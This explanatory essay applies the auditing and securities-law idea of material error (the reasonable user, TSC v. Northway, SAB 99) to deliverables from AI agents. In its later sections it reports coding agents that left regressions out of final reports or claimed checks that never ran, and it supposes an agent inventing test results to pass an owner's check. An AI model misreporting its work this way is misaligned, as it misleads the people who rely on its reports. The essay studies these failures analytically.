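# The reasonable-user test for material errors in the work of AI agents

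## What materiality means and who the reasonable user is

Materiality is a concept from auditing, accounting and securities law. An error in a report is material if it would probably matter to someone making a decision. A large company's books nearly always contain some mistakes, and an auditor who tried to find every one would never finish, so auditors look for material errors and tolerate the rest.

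People who hand work to AI systems have a similar problem. An *agent* is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, using tools, and returns a result. Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, a paper on legal liability for such systems, contrasts two requests. A language model asked to draft an email writes the text, and the user decides whether to send it. An agent asked to book the cheapest flight to a conference may search several airlines, compare prices, enter the payment details and buy the ticket unsupervised. The *principal*, a term from the law on people who act for others, is the person or organisation for whom the agent does the task. The *deliverable* is the code, analysis, document or email that the agent hands over.

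Suppose a bakery owner who is considering opening a second shop gives an agent four years of till records and asks for an analysis of her sales. The agent returns a six-page report with three errors. It misspells the name of her flour supplier, labels a chart of monthly sales "weekly sales", and gives sales growth as 9 per cent a year, when sales grew 9 per cent over the whole period, or about 3 per cent a year. The owner had planned to sign a lease if sales were growing by at least 6 per cent a year. That figure is her decision threshold, the value at which she would switch from one choice to the other. The reported growth rate is above the threshold and the true rate is below it, so the error would change her decision.

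### Correct, and important

Anyone with the report and the till records can check whether the report is correct, and will find three errors. Judging whether an error matters also requires knowing that the owner has a lease to sign, where her threshold lies, and what she already knows. The chart label makes her sales look more than four times as high as they are, but she knows what she takes in a week and would see the mistake at once. The wrong growth rate looks ordinary, so she could rely on it and lose the business.

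Some researchers who test agents already treat the two questions separately. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), a language model judge reads the conversation and the agent's actions, lists the errors and gives each a severity score from 0 to 10, which the researchers then convert to low, medium or high. If the bakery owner never mentioned the lease to the agent, nothing in that record shows that the growth rate matters more than any other number, and the judge has to guess how severe an error in it is.

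A reviewer with twenty minutes has to ask first which figures matter. Checking them all would take up the hours the owner hoped to save by delegating, and asking only whether each figure is correct gives her no reason to start with any particular one. If she asks which number could change her mind, she recomputes the growth rate first. Auditors work in the same order. Under the international standard on materiality, they decide during planning what size of error would be material, and that judgment shapes which checks they run and how extensive those checks are.

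The same goes for whoever reports errors to her. A list of forty corrections with the growth rate at number thirty-one is close to useless. Terrell (2021), in *Materiality In Review*, recounts that the US Supreme Court worried that if the bar for materiality were too low, managers afraid of lawsuits would bury shareholders in trivia. Users of agents run into something like this problem. *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025) sorts users' experiences under labels that include one for doubts about whether data are trustworthy and another for too much text.

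### The auditors' definition

In 2019, the Auditing Standards Board of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), which writes auditing standards in the United States, changed its description of materiality. The amendment, Statement on Auditing Standards No. 138, introduced the "reasonable user" for whom the test is named. According to the Journal of Accountancy's *ASB aligns with other US standard setters on materiality* (2019), an error or omission is now material if there is a "substantial likelihood" that, alone or together with others, it would influence the judgment a reasonable user makes based on the financial statements.

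Under this definition, leaving something out counts as much as getting it wrong. "Substantial likelihood" echoes the Supreme Court's wording in *TSC v. Northway* and means more than a bare possibility. An error need only influence the judgment, so it can be material without reversing the decision. For example, an owner with a threshold of 2 per cent would open the shop at either growth rate, but if growth were 3 per cent she might hold out for a shorter lease.

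The phrase "in the aggregate" covers small errors that add up. If the bakery makes £4 of profit on every £100 of sales, and the agent understates each of its costs by 2 per cent, the report will show a profit of about £5.90. Each error is small, but together they overstate the profit by almost half. Auditors guard against this by working to a stricter limit, called performance materiality, than the one they apply to the accounts as a whole.

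The older American wording treated errors as material if they "could reasonably be expected to influence the economic decisions of users", according to freewritings.law's *AICPA Issues Statements on Standards Amending Concept of Materiality* (2020). On paper, changing "could" to "would" sets a higher threshold for materiality. But the board made the change to match the description that American courts and regulators use, and it neither expected nor intended audit practice to change.

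International accounting rules still use the word "could". The *Conceptual Framework* of the IFRS Foundation, which oversees those rules, also covers information that a company obscures, as well as information it omits or misstates. Including obscured information suits the work of agents, which can write a great deal quickly. A report that announces strong growth in its summary but gives the true figure of 3 per cent in a footnote on page six has obscured that figure.

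In an agent's work, then, a *material error* is a misstatement or omission that a reasonable user would be substantially likely to consider important to a decision based on the deliverable. This definition sets no numerical threshold. Auditors often start from one, such as 5 per cent of pre-tax profit, and then consider qualitative factors, the features of an error other than its size. The FASB, the American accounting standard setter, doubts that any general rule could determine materiality. Its *Conceptual Framework for Financial Reporting* (2018) describes materiality as a judgment that only people who understand the particular facts can properly make.

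### What auditors may assume about the reader

An auditor cannot interview every investor, so the standards supply an imagined one. International Standard on Auditing 320, published by the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), has the fullest description. In the IAASB's *Materiality in Planning and Performing an Audit* (2010), the auditor may reasonably assume that users:

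- know a reasonable amount about business, economic activity and accounting, and are willing to study the statements with reasonable diligence;
- understand that companies prepare accounts, and auditors check them, only to levels of materiality;
- recognise that some amounts are uncertain, because they rest on estimates, judgment and guesses about the future;
- make reasonable economic decisions on the basis of what they read.

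The AICPA's list is nearly identical. The FRC, the British regulator, kept the same assumptions when it updated its version, *ISA (UK) 320* (2025). These assumptions may change, since the IAASB's *Summary Work Plan for 2024-2027* (2026) schedules a revision of the international standard to begin in 2027.

Someone who delegates to an agent may fit this description only in part. The bakery owner understands the bread trade better than the agent does, but she may not know how to work out an annual growth rate, and that may be why she delegated. FASB concedes that even well-informed, diligent readers sometimes need an adviser to understand complex matters, and in this case the agent was her adviser.

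A standard that assumes a diligent user does not fit people who delegate to save time. The interviews in *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (2026) include a small-business owner who had a chatbot build an investor presentation on a short deadline and nearly embarrassed herself in front of the investors. A German lawyer in the same study, who uses chatbots for translation in her practice, said that wrong results can be so believable that they are hard to detect. These people used chatbots rather than agents, and a handful of interviews cannot show how common such cases are, but they do show that people with decisions to make sometimes lack the time or the means to check. The researchers also found that participants who felt more capable thanks to AI did not much change their habits after errors, even consequential ones. A principal's continued use of an agent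 therefore does not show that its errors were immaterial.

The assumption that users accept figures as approximate is less safe for an agent's work than for audited accounts. Readers of audited accounts can learn from the audit report that the accounts are right only "in all material respects". An agent's analysis usually comes with no stated tolerance, and a growth rate of 9.3 per cent looks exact. FASB treats an estimate as faithful even if it is not accurate in all respects, provided that the preparer clearly describes it as an estimate, explains the limits of the method and applies a suitable method without error. An agent could at least correct the impression of exactness with two sentences that label the figure as an estimate and explain the method's limits.

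The assumption that the user makes reasonable decisions holds best, because delegating work to an agent does not make the owner bad at making decisions. The problem is that she makes a sensible decision based on a wrong number.

If the hurried reader replaced the diligent one to fix the mismatch, an error on a page that the owner never opens would count as immaterial, because it would influence no judgment of hers. An agent could then reduce its material errors by writing reports too long to read. The accounting frameworks of FASB and the IFRS Foundation avoid this problem because, under both, information can be capable of making a difference to a decision even if some users choose not to take advantage of it.

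But the imagined reader can also be too diligent. She would recompute the growth rate from the table, find the mistake and come to no harm, so the worst error in the report would again look harmless. FASB's definition refers to a reasonable person "relying upon the report", which suggests a reader between these two extremes. Someone who relies on an analysis reads all of it carefully but does not redo it. That seems to be the right reader to imagine for delegated work.

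### The reader and the doer

FASB's "reasonable person" differs from the better-known one in negligence law. CALI's *Negligence*, a chapter of a casebook on tort law, explains that a court asks what a reasonable person would have done in the circumstances. The reasonable person in negligence law therefore stands in for whoever does the work, while the reasonable user in auditing is someone who only reads it.

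The two tests can give opposite results for the same deliverable. If the till exported a corrupted file and no careful analyst would have noticed, the agent did nothing unreasonable, but the growth rate is still wrong and material. An agent that made up the flour supplier's opening hours would be careless, but the error would be immaterial because the hours have no bearing on the lease. Tort law does not expect people to behave perfectly, as CALI's *Introduction to Negligence* points out, so a material error may be nobody's fault.

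Despite its similar name, Yao's proposed "Reasonable Agent" standard concerns the conduct of the party doing the work. It sets a duty of care for developers, whose systems would have to ask for confirmation before high-risk actions, show their sources and uncertainty, check regularly that they are still pursuing the user's goals, and keep tamper-evident logs. Meeting these requirements would not rule out errors in the output, such as a wrong growth rate.

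A reader who acts on an agent's work can also be negligent. Yao discusses *Mata v. Avianca*, in which lawyers filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented, and argues that professionals have a duty to question the advice they rely on. The error was material if the invented decisions mattered to the brief's argument, regardless of who was to blame or whether the lawyers should have checked.

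### How a deliverable differs from a company's accounts

Under ISA 320, auditors consider the common needs of users as a group and disregard the possible effect on specific individuals, whose needs "may vary widely". US federal accounting also considers a class of readers, but gives slightly more weight to their particular needs. *SFFAC 9*, a statement of accounting concepts for government, directs accountants to consider "the specific needs of a reasonable user", because readers of government accounts have different purposes from investors. An agent usually has one principal, for example someone with one lease and a threshold of 6 per cent. Lawyers would call her a known user, a reader whose purposes the maker of the work knows or should know, and the test can use her actual threshold instead of an average investor's.

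The agent can also ask the bakery owner what the analysis is for before it starts, and she can demand the growth rate year by year. The IFRS Foundation directs company accounts at investors and lenders because many of them cannot require a company to give them information and must rely on what it publishes, whereas the company's managers can get what they need internally. The bakery owner is closer to a manager. Questions take time, and she has to suspect something before she can ask about it. But if a one-line question to her would have revealed the lease, not knowing about it is a poor reason to call an error immaterial.

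Materiality also depends on what people later do with the work. The IFRS Foundation names in advance the decisions that accounts should serve: buying, selling or holding shares and debt, making or settling loans, and voting or otherwise influencing management. An agent's deliverable has no such list. In the spring the owner may attach the analysis to a loan application, and a bank officer who doesn't know what a bakery sells in a week will believe the label "weekly sales". A year later another agent, paying her invoices, may copy the supplier's name from the report, fail to match it to the mill's bill and hold back the payment. An auditor who learns something during an audit that would have led to a different materiality level at the outset has to revise the level. The agent that wrote the sales analysis can't do the same, because its run will have ended long before the bank officer opens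 the file.

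## TSC v. Northway: how likely an error must be to matter

The phrase "substantial likelihood" goes back to a 1969 takeover. National Industries wanted to buy TSC Industries, and TSC's shareholders had to vote on the sale. The two companies sent them a proxy statement, the document shareholders receive before a vote, that left out several facts. In *TSC Industries, Inc. v. Northway, Inc.* (1976), the U.S. Supreme Court settled how important a missing fact must be for the law to treat the omission as misleading.

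### The missing facts

In February 1969 National bought 34 per cent of TSC's voting shares from TSC's founder and his family. The founder and his son left the board, and five National nominees joined it. In October the board approved a plan to liquidate TSC and sell everything to National, with National's nominees abstaining. For each common share, a TSC shareholder would receive half a share of National's preferred stock and one and a half warrants. A warrant is a right to buy a share at a fixed price until a set date. Northway, a TSC shareholder, sued the day before the shareholders met to vote on the plan. They approved it, and the exchange went ahead.

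Some of the omissions concerned National's control of TSC. The companies did not tell shareholders that National's president chaired TSC's board, or that its executive vice president chaired TSC's executive committee. They also did not mention that their own filings with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) described National as possibly TSC's "parent".

The rest concerned whether the price was good. The companies reported that an investment bank, Hornblower & Weeks-Hemphill, Noyes, considered the offer fair. They left out a later letter in which the bank valued the warrants at about $3.50 each, below the $5.25 market price printed in the statement. They also left out large purchases of National's shares by a mutual fund with ties to National. Northway thought these purchases suggested manipulation of the share price.

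The Court of Appeals ruled for Northway without a trial, treating as material any fact that a reasonable shareholder "might consider important". The Supreme Court reversed without dissent. Justice Thurgood Marshall's opinion set a stricter test, which required a "substantial likelihood" that the missing fact would matter to a reasonable shareholder deciding how to vote. He restated the test as a substantial likelihood that the fact would have significantly altered the "total mix" of information available to the shareholder.

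The total mix explains why the omissions about control did not win the case for Northway. Shareholders could already read, in prominent places, that National owned 34 per cent of TSC, that nobody else owned more than 10 per cent, and that five of the ten directors were National's nominees. These facts showed that National had influence over TSC, and the two chairmanships did not obviously add much. Marshall noted that if the companies had hidden the 34 per cent stake and the five directors, the statement would unquestionably have been materially misleading.

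In the same way, suppose the bakery owner's agent doesn't mention that her sales growth slowed last year. If the report includes a table of sales for each year, she can see the slowdown herself. If it gives only the four-year average, she can't, and the omission is much more serious.

### One share, three premiums

The dispute over the warrants is about their price. About 487,000 National warrants were already on the market, and the exchange would add roughly 2.6 million more. The bank expected the price to fall, so it used a price of $3.50. The table shows what a holder of one TSC common share would receive under three sets of prices from the opinion.

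| | Prices printed in the statement (7 November) | Same prices, but warrants at $3.50 | Early October prices, warrants at $3.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half a share of National preferred | $8.31 | $8.31 | $8.00 |
| One and a half warrants | $7.88 | $5.25 | $5.25 |
| Total received | $16.19 | $13.56 | $13.25 |
| Market price of the TSC share | $13.25 | $13.25 | $11.63 |
| Premium | $2.94 (22%) | $0.31 (2%) | $1.62 (14%) |

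The Court of Appeals compared 22 per cent with 2 per cent and concluded that TSC and National had published the good news and hidden the bad. The companies replied that 2 per cent was the wrong figure. TSC's share price had risen from $11.63 to $13.25 within a month, and they attributed the rise to investors hearing about the offer. If so, the November price already included part of the premium, and the fair comparison was with the price in early October, when the companies set the terms.

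A shareholder who will accept the offer only for a premium of at least 10 per cent would vote yes at 22 per cent, no at 2 per cent and yes at 14 per cent. The missing letter would therefore change her vote if the Court of Appeals picked the right prices, but not if the companies did. A shareholder who wanted 20 per cent would change her vote on either calculation, while one who would settle for 1 per cent would vote yes at all three premiums.

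Deciding which prices were right required evidence about why TSC's shares had risen. The Supreme Court therefore left it to the jury, or to the judge in a trial without one, to decide whether the statement would have led a shareholder to work out the premium from the November prices, and whether the gap between 22 and 14 per cent mattered. Marshall wrote that such questions call for "delicate assessments" of what a reasonable shareholder would infer. A judge may answer them without a trial only if the answer is so obvious that reasonable minds could not differ. The Court held that the importance of the bank's letter was open to argument, not that the letter was immaterial.

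Judges do sometimes decide the point themselves, and the result can depend on which figure they compare the error with. *Securities Law* (2012), a comment in the Harvard Law Review, criticises a 2011 ruling about a property lender that had not disclosed trouble with $51.5 million of its loans. The appeals court compared those loans with the lender's whole portfolio and found the problem too small to matter. The loans came to 4.9 per cent of the lender's assets but 17.8 per cent of its equity, the part that belongs to shareholders, who had brought the suit. Anyone who calls an agent's error "only 5 per cent" should likewise be able to say what it is 5 per cent of, and why that total matters to the reader.

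The companies also argued in their defence that the bank still considered the offer fair after its letter about the warrants. Marshall answered that a court cannot assume shareholders look only at the bank's conclusion and ignore its reasons. Marshall's reasoning also applies to an agent that correctly recommends signing a lease but gets the rent wrong. The owner may use the rent figure to negotiate, or to decide how much weight to give the recommendation.

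### Why the vote need not have changed

The wrong growth rate in the bakery report is an easy case because it would change the owner's decision. Neither the test in *TSC* nor the auditors' definition requires that much. Northway had to prove only that the missing facts would have had "actual significance" in a reasonable shareholder's deliberations, not that they would have changed anyone's vote. The Court could have adopted a stricter test from a 1968 appeals decision: whether the shareholder would otherwise have "taken a contrary course".

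The Supreme Court gave reasons for setting a lower standard. Ideally, Marshall conceded, a court would find out whether the shareholders would have approved the sale if they had known the truth. But no court can establish that with certainty afterwards, and doubts about how much a missing fact mattered will be common. He resolved those doubts in favour of the shareholders because the rule exists to prevent misleading statements and managers control what goes into a proxy statement.

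Both reasons also apply to delegated work. A year after signing the lease, the bakery owner cannot reliably say what she would have done if she had known the right growth rate. She might have signed anyway because she liked the premises so much. She also sees only what the agent puts in the report. Suppose the agent notices that the first year's till records are missing three weeks of December, which makes first-year sales look too low and growth look too fast. If the agent cannot tell whether knowing this would change her mind, it should tell her about the gap.

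### The avalanche

If an agent reports every doubt, though, the reader may get forty of them. Marshall objected to the word "might" mainly because it would lead fearful managers to bury shareholders in "an avalanche of trivial information".

Fifty years later, the chairman of the SEC thinks Marshall's warning has come true. Atkins (2026), in *Remarks by Chair Atkins on Disclosure Reform and Shareholder Proposal Policy*, quoted the warning and complained that investors struggle with today's long annual reports or ignore them. One proposal would let companies leave out otherwise required items that are not material. According to Mayer Brown's *Chair Atkins Addresses Materiality And Shareholder Proposal Reform*, Atkins cautioned that this will help only if companies choose to leave items out, since the SEC cannot force them to write less. He also wants to make it cheaper and more attractive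 to be a public company, so his speech argues for a policy and does not measure what investors read.

Companies told accounting standard setters something similar. The IFRS Foundation's *Definition of Material* (2018), which explains a change to the international rules, reports that the difficulty with materiality was mostly behavioural. Some companies treated the disclosure requirements as a checklist because this took less effort than judging what mattered, and auditors and regulators were less likely to challenge the result.

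Agents could make this worse. A company spends lawyers' fees and managers' time on a long filing, but an agent can add a page of caveats with very little effort, so nearly all the burden falls on the reader. A developer who expects to be blamed for every fault an agent fails to flag, but not for unnecessary flags, has a reason to build an agent that flags everything.

The *TSC* opinion helps somewhat with choosing. The Supreme Court held that if the mutual fund's purchases involved no manipulation, the companies could not have misled anyone by omitting facts that merely suggested it. But if the people who wrote the statement were unsure who controlled TSC, Marshall would not accept their doubt as a reason to omit facts that plainly suggested control.

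An agent could sort its doubts this way. If it suspected that the till had recorded some sales twice, but checked and found no duplicates, it can leave that suspicion out of the report. It should include the gap in December, which it could not fill and which affects the growth rate.

Where a fact is disclosed also matters. Terrell describes a "buried facts" doctrine, under which a company can be liable for disclosing a fact but hiding it among less important ones. In the leading case, from 1971, the trial court held that the more material a fact is, the more prominently a company should present it. The missing weeks belong next to the growth rate, where the owner will see them when she reads the number.

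### Might, could and probable

Accounting standard setters have tried several wordings for the same threshold. The International Accounting Standards Board (IASB), which writes the IFRS Foundation's rules, used to call an error material if it "could" influence users' decisions. Some people complained that almost anything could influence somebody. *Definition of Material* (2018) changed the phrase to "could reasonably be expected to influence". The board refused requests to go further and write "would" because, according to the IFRS Foundation's account of the reasons, it feared that people might then presume information immaterial until someone proved that it would influence a decision.

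In 2010 FASB adopted a lower threshold, matching the international definition at the time, under which information was material if omitting or misstating it "could influence decisions". This put FASB at odds with the American courts, the SEC and the country's auditing standards. In 2015 it proposed to call materiality a legal concept and to endorse the Supreme Court's definition. Companies and accountants objected that this might leave the judgment to lawyers, and some disliked taking a definition from fraud cases. In 2018 FASB restored its older wording, under which an error is material if it is "probable" that correcting it would have changed or influenced the judgment of a reasonable person relying on the report.

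Nobody has put an official number on any of these phrases. Terrell found from dictionary definitions that a 40 or even 35 per cent chance could count as a "substantial" likelihood. He still thinks the Supreme Court meant more than 50 per cent, partly because it rejected "might" and partly because it wrote "substantially likely" instead of "substantial likelihood" in a 2011 case. This is one lawyer's reading, and he acknowledges that the Court may have avoided a number on purpose.

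To see what the wordings would do in practice, suppose an agent has counted the bakery's gift vouchers as sales on the day it sold them, not on the day customers spent them. Imagine a hundred reasonable owners in the same position:

- If three of them would give this any weight, only "might" and the old "could" clearly cover it.
- If thirty would, the IASB's present wording arguably covers it too, but "probable" does not.
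- If seventy would, every version covers it.

The choice of words matters in the middle case, though even there the practical difference may be small. The IASB did not expect its new wording to change the substance of the existing requirements, and the American auditors expected no change in practice when they moved from "could" to "would". "Might" is the outlier, because all three cases would count as material under it.

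The IASB's worry about proof does suggest using the two tests at different stages. An agent that is still writing its report often knows little about the reader and would struggle to show that she would care about the vouchers, so "could reasonably be expected to" seems the better test at that stage. Someone who judges the report afterwards, knowing about the lease and the 6 per cent threshold, can fairly apply the stricter American test.

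### Faults that may never cause harm

The chairmanships and the bank's letter already existed when TSC and National printed their statement, but an agent's doubts are often about events that may never happen, such as a program failing. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Basic v. Levinson* (1988) extended the *TSC* test to uncertain events.

Basic Incorporated made materials for the steel industry. From September 1976 its officers discussed a merger with Combustion Engineering, and in 1977 and 1978 Basic publicly denied three times that it was negotiating. The Los Angeles Times (1988) recounted that as late as 6 November 1978, Basic's directors claimed to know of nothing that could explain the rise in the share price. Six weeks later the board accepted an offer of $46 a share. People who had sold their shares in the meantime sued.

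Basic argued that merger talks cannot be material until the parties agree in principle on the price and structure of the deal. One argument for this rule was that news of early talks would mislead investors, because so many talks collapse. The Supreme Court rejected that argument, quoting another court's remark that it "assumes that investors are nitwits", unable to understand a risk even when told about it. A fixed rule would be easy to apply, but if a single fact decided every case, some immaterial information would count as material or some material information would not.

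The Court weighed how likely an event was against how much it would matter if it happened. Being bought is the most important thing that can happen to a small company, so merger talks can become material early, even if most such talks fail.

Suppose the bakery owner asks an agent for a program that prints labels for her cakes, using a spreadsheet of ingredients. The agent has two doubts about the program:

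- There is an 80 per cent chance that it will cut off long cake names, which would cost her £20 a year in reprinted labels. The expected cost is 0.8 × £20 = £16 a year.
- There is a 0.5 per cent chance each year that a change in the ingredients will not reach the label, and a cake containing nuts will go out without a warning. If a recall and compensation would cost £200,000, the expected cost is 0.005 × £200,000 = £1,000 a year.

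An agent that reported only the problems it thought likely would warn her about the cake names but not the nuts. Multiplying probability by magnitude makes the nuts matter about sixty times as much. Even that figure is too low, because it leaves out the harm to the customer and the possibility that a £200,000 bill might close the bakery. The Court spoke of balancing the two factors, never of multiplying them, which leaves room for considerations like these.

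Taken too far, this reasoning brings back the avalanche of trivial information. Almost any program could conceivably cause a disaster, and a large enough disaster outweighs any small probability. The Supreme Court looked for evidence that a merger was really in prospect, such as board resolutions, instructions to investment bankers and actual negotiations. For an agent, the equivalent would be a test that failed once in two hundred runs, or a step it couldn't try out. A general warning that software may contain errors has no such evidence behind it, and the owner can't act on it.

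The Court also said that a company does not make its talks material simply by denying them. A false statement about something insignificant is still immaterial. If the agent falsely claims to have checked the spelling of every cake name, it probably makes no difference to the owner. But if the agent claims to have tested the labels for every recipe, she will use that claim to decide whether to check the labels herself. If it is false, she may skip the one check that would have caught the missing nut warning.

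## The SEC's 1999 bulletin: why a small error can be material

In *TSC*, the Supreme Court did not say how large an error must be to be material. Many companies and auditors relied on a rule of thumb that an error of less than 5 per cent is immaterial. The SEC's *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99* (1999) explains why that rule cannot settle whether an error is material. The bulletin gives the views of the commission's accounting staff and is not itself law.

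The staff began with a hypothetical company whose managers or auditor find several errors in the year-end accounts. Together, the errors overstate net income by 4 per cent and earnings per share by two cents, also 4 per cent. No item is wrong by more than 5 per cent, so the managers and the auditor call the errors immaterial and leave the accounts as they are.

### What two cents can hide

Two cents is 4 per cent of 50 cents, so the company really earned about 50 cents a share and reported 52. The staff gave no further figures, but it is easy to add some:

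- If analysts had forecast 51 cents, the company missed the forecast, but its accounts show that it beat it.
- If the company earned 51 cents the year before, its earnings fell, but its accounts show a rise.
- If analysts had forecast 40 cents and the company earned 38 the year before, the two cents probably change nobody's mind.

The error is 4 per cent in each case, so the percentage does not show which case is harmless. The staff said that the company may not assume the error is immaterial without looking at the circumstances, or what the Supreme Court called the "total mix". They did not say that the error was material.

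The SEC's staff did not object to using a 5 per cent threshold as a first step, since most small errors are unlikely to matter. But they rejected "exclusive reliance" on a percentage, which they said had no basis in law or in the accounting literature.

The SEC's staff also worried about abuse, because some companies treated the 5 per cent threshold as an allowance for errors. FindLaw's *SEC Release On Materiality In Financial Disclosure* quotes Arthur Levitt, then the SEC's chairman, on companies that deliberately recorded errors within a set percentage and, when questioned, answered sheepishly, "It doesn't matter. It's immaterial." The staff wrote the bulletin in response to his complaint. According to the SEC's announcement, its chief accountant, Lynn Turner, thought the bulletin contained nothing new but was a needed reminder. Thomson Reuters' *No Need to Change SEC Guidance on Materiality*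 (2024) reports that experts, including Turner, the bulletin's architect, told an SEC advisory committee 25 years later that it had held up well.

For much of an agent's work, a percentage isn't useful even as a first step. One wrong line in a 2,000-line program is 0.05 per cent of the program, whether the line is a comment or a command that deletes the customer list. A missing "not" in an email is also a small share of the text, whatever its effect. Someone judging such errors has to start with the qualitative factors.

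### The qualitative factors in an agent's work

The staff listed nine features that may make a small error material, and said there are others. The table gives invented examples of six of the nine, in work an agent might do for the bakery owner. Every error in the table is smaller than 5 per cent.

| Qualitative factor | The truth | What the agent writes | Size of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A masked trend | Wedding cake sales fell from £20,600 to £20,200 | They rose to £20,800 | 3% |
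| A loss turned into a profit | The delivery round brings in £30,000 and costs £30,600 | It costs £29,700 | 3% |
| A missed target hidden | The new ordering page loads in 2.05 seconds, and she asked for 2 | It loads in 1.97 seconds | 4% |
| A contract breached | Her lowest bank balance was £19,600, and her loan requires £20,000 | It was £20,100 | 3% |
| A regulation breached | Cream cakes may stay out of the fridge for 4 hours | Staff may leave them out for 4 hours 10 minutes | 4% |
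| An exact quantity misstated | The rent in the lease is £1,950 a month | The rent is £1,900 a month | 3% |

Except for the rent, the error in each example crosses a line, such as last year's sales, zero profit or the bank's minimum balance. In these cases, the error matters if it is larger than the gap between the true figure and the line. The delivery round loses £600, so leaving out £900 of costs turns the loss into a reported profit of £300. If the round made £10,000 a year, the same omission would hardly matter. A decision threshold, such as the owner's 6 per cent for signing the lease, is also a line of this kind, but she sets it herself.

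The rent is different because it is printed in the lease, so she has no reason to expect any error in it. By contrast, if the agent forecasts weekly takings of £1,900 for the new shop and they turn out to be £1,950, nobody would call that a mistake. The SEC staff quoted FASB's explanation that the less precisely a figure can be determined, the more error is tolerable. A company can count its unpaid bills more accurately than it can predict the cost of a lawsuit, so an error that is material in the bills may be trivial in the prediction.

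An omission can also mask a trend. *AgentSWE* (2026) tested whether coding agents can build and improve other agents to order. One builder, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, recorded four regressions (results that had got worse) for the version it delivered but left them out of its final report. Someone deciding whether to replace an old version with a new one would want to know about them.

Another factor is whether the error concerns a part of the business that managers have described as important. For an agent, that means the part the principal asked about. If the owner wants to know whether to open on Sundays, a small error in the Sunday figures deserves more attention than a larger one in the Tuesday figures. The staff also required companies to consider small errors both individually and together, and did not let an error in one direction excuse a material error in the other.

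The two remaining factors apply less well to agents. The first is whether the error raises managers' pay, for example by triggering a bonus. An agent gets no bonus, but the factor still applies if the bakery's shop manager uses an agent to write the report that determines his bonus. The other is whether the error conceals an unlawful transaction. An agent that only analyses till records has made no transactions to conceal, though one with access to the owner's bank account could have made some.

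The staff also let companies consider how their share price had reacted to similar news. If a company expects an error to move its share price, it should take that into account, but an error may be material even if the company expects no reaction. For a bakery report, the nearest equivalent is a complaint from the owner, which has the same limitation. A complaint suggests that an error mattered, but if she doesn't complain, she may just not have found it yet.

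### Intent as evidence

The SEC staff warned companies not to assume that small deliberate errors are immaterial. Intent does not make an error material, but it can be significant evidence that the error is material. A manager who moves two cents of earnings into this year presumably thinks investors will care about the difference, and because he knows his investors, his opinion is some evidence that they will.

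Lack of intent does not make an error immaterial, because an investor who relies on a wrong number is no better off if the mistake was innocent. In *Assessing Materiality*, a statement he made as the SEC's acting chief accountant, Munter (2022) described companies that called an error immaterial because many others had made the same one, which they said showed it was not deliberate. He did not find this argument persuasive.

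It is unclear whether an agent can intend anything, so it helps to see how much of the argument holds without assuming that it can. Suppose the bakery owner will accept the new ordering page only with a test report showing that it handled 200 orders without a fault. The agent writes that all 200 orders succeeded, but its log shows that it never ran the test. We would infer that a human contractor who did this expected to lose the job if he told the truth.

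That inference is unnecessary with the agent. The owner asked for the test because she did not want a page that loses orders, and the page would have failed her check without the invented result. Both facts suggest that the invention is material, whatever the agent wanted or believed. The evidence here comes from the owner who set the check, whereas for a human it comes from the person who made the misstatement.

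The strength of this evidence therefore depends on the check. Suppose the owner's template for reports requires at least six pages, and the agent reaches the sixth by inventing a paragraph about the history of sourdough. The invented paragraph also satisfies a check, but a rule about length is weak evidence of what she needs to know before signing a lease. An automatic check that nobody remembers setting up is even weaker evidence.

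A fabricated result may also matter because it casts doubt on the agent's other results. The SEC staff thought investors would care about any practice that in effect let managers adjust every earnings figure within some margin. Similarly, an owner who learns that the agent invented one test result has reason to recheck the others, including those that are correct.

*AgentSWE* includes a case close to this one. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, reported that the final version of its program produced the required output in both trial cases, but the file it delivered differed from every version it had run. The researchers established this by comparing the report with the log, without needing to know what the model intended. The program may still have worked, but the model had told the user about a check that never took place. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*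 (2026) describes earlier research that recommends tying an agent's status reports to the commands it ran, the changes it made to files and checks of the resulting system.

### Companies as judges of their own errors

When a company finds an error in its old accounts, it is the first to judge whether the error is material. If the error is material, the company has to restate the accounts and publicly warn investors not to rely on the old ones. If it isn't, the company can correct it quietly or sometimes leave it alone. Companies therefore have a strong reason to judge an error immaterial. In *The Materiality of Accounting Errors* (2019), Acito, Burks and Johnson studied how companies make this judgment.

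Between 2009 and 2015, companies disclosed 2,748 corrections of errors that they considered immaterial. The SEC asked for an explanation in 116 cases, and 108 of the explanations became public. In 76 of them, the company stated the error's largest effect on earnings in any one period. Half of these figures were at least 23.7 per cent, and three-quarters were at least 7.9 per cent. The researchers also calculated the effect of some of the errors on 154 individual quarters and years. It exceeded 5 per cent in 78 of them.

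This happens less often than the sample suggests, because the SEC was more likely to ask about large errors and cases with several errors. Some companies may also have improved their reasoning after receiving the SEC's letter. But companies clearly still dismissed some large errors after the staff issued the bulletin, which was meant to stop them from dismissing even small ones.

A common excuse was that earnings had been unusually low, which can be a good argument if it is true. If the bakery normally makes £20,000 a year but made £2,000 last year because the oven broke, an error of £500 is 25 per cent of last year's profit but only 2.5 per cent of a normal year's. If the bakery usually makes £2,000, the error is 25 per cent of a normal year's profit too.

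Acito and colleagues checked the 69 quarters and years for which companies made this claim, nearly all about earnings and a few about cash flow. They compared each supposedly low figure with the company's average over the previous three years. In 15 cases, the figure equalled or exceeded the average. They excluded three of these because the companies were close to breaking even, which left 12 suspect claims, or 17 per cent of the 69. When they instead compared each figure with the periods just before and after it, they found 18 suspect claims, or 26 per cent. The SEC challenged none of the 69.

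Other companies changed the figure they measured against. Albany International conceded that its error exceeded 10 per cent of net income, but argued that investors paid more attention to a measure of profit that leaves out items such as interest and tax. The error was less than 3 per cent of that measure. The argument may be right, but the company was free to choose the denominator and chose one that made the error look small.

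About half of the companies addressed all nine qualitative factors. Among those that addressed only some, about four in five didn't discuss whether the item could be measured exactly. The researchers suspect that some left this factor out on purpose because the answer often counts against the company, though others may have thought it unimportant. No company conceded that its error had masked a trend.

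Companies in the study usually disclosed the large percentage and then explained why it did not matter. The study did not find that they hid the size of their errors, and they were no more likely to leave out the worst periods than other periods. This suggests that someone relying on a report should trust the maker's account of what went wrong more than its view of how much the error matters.

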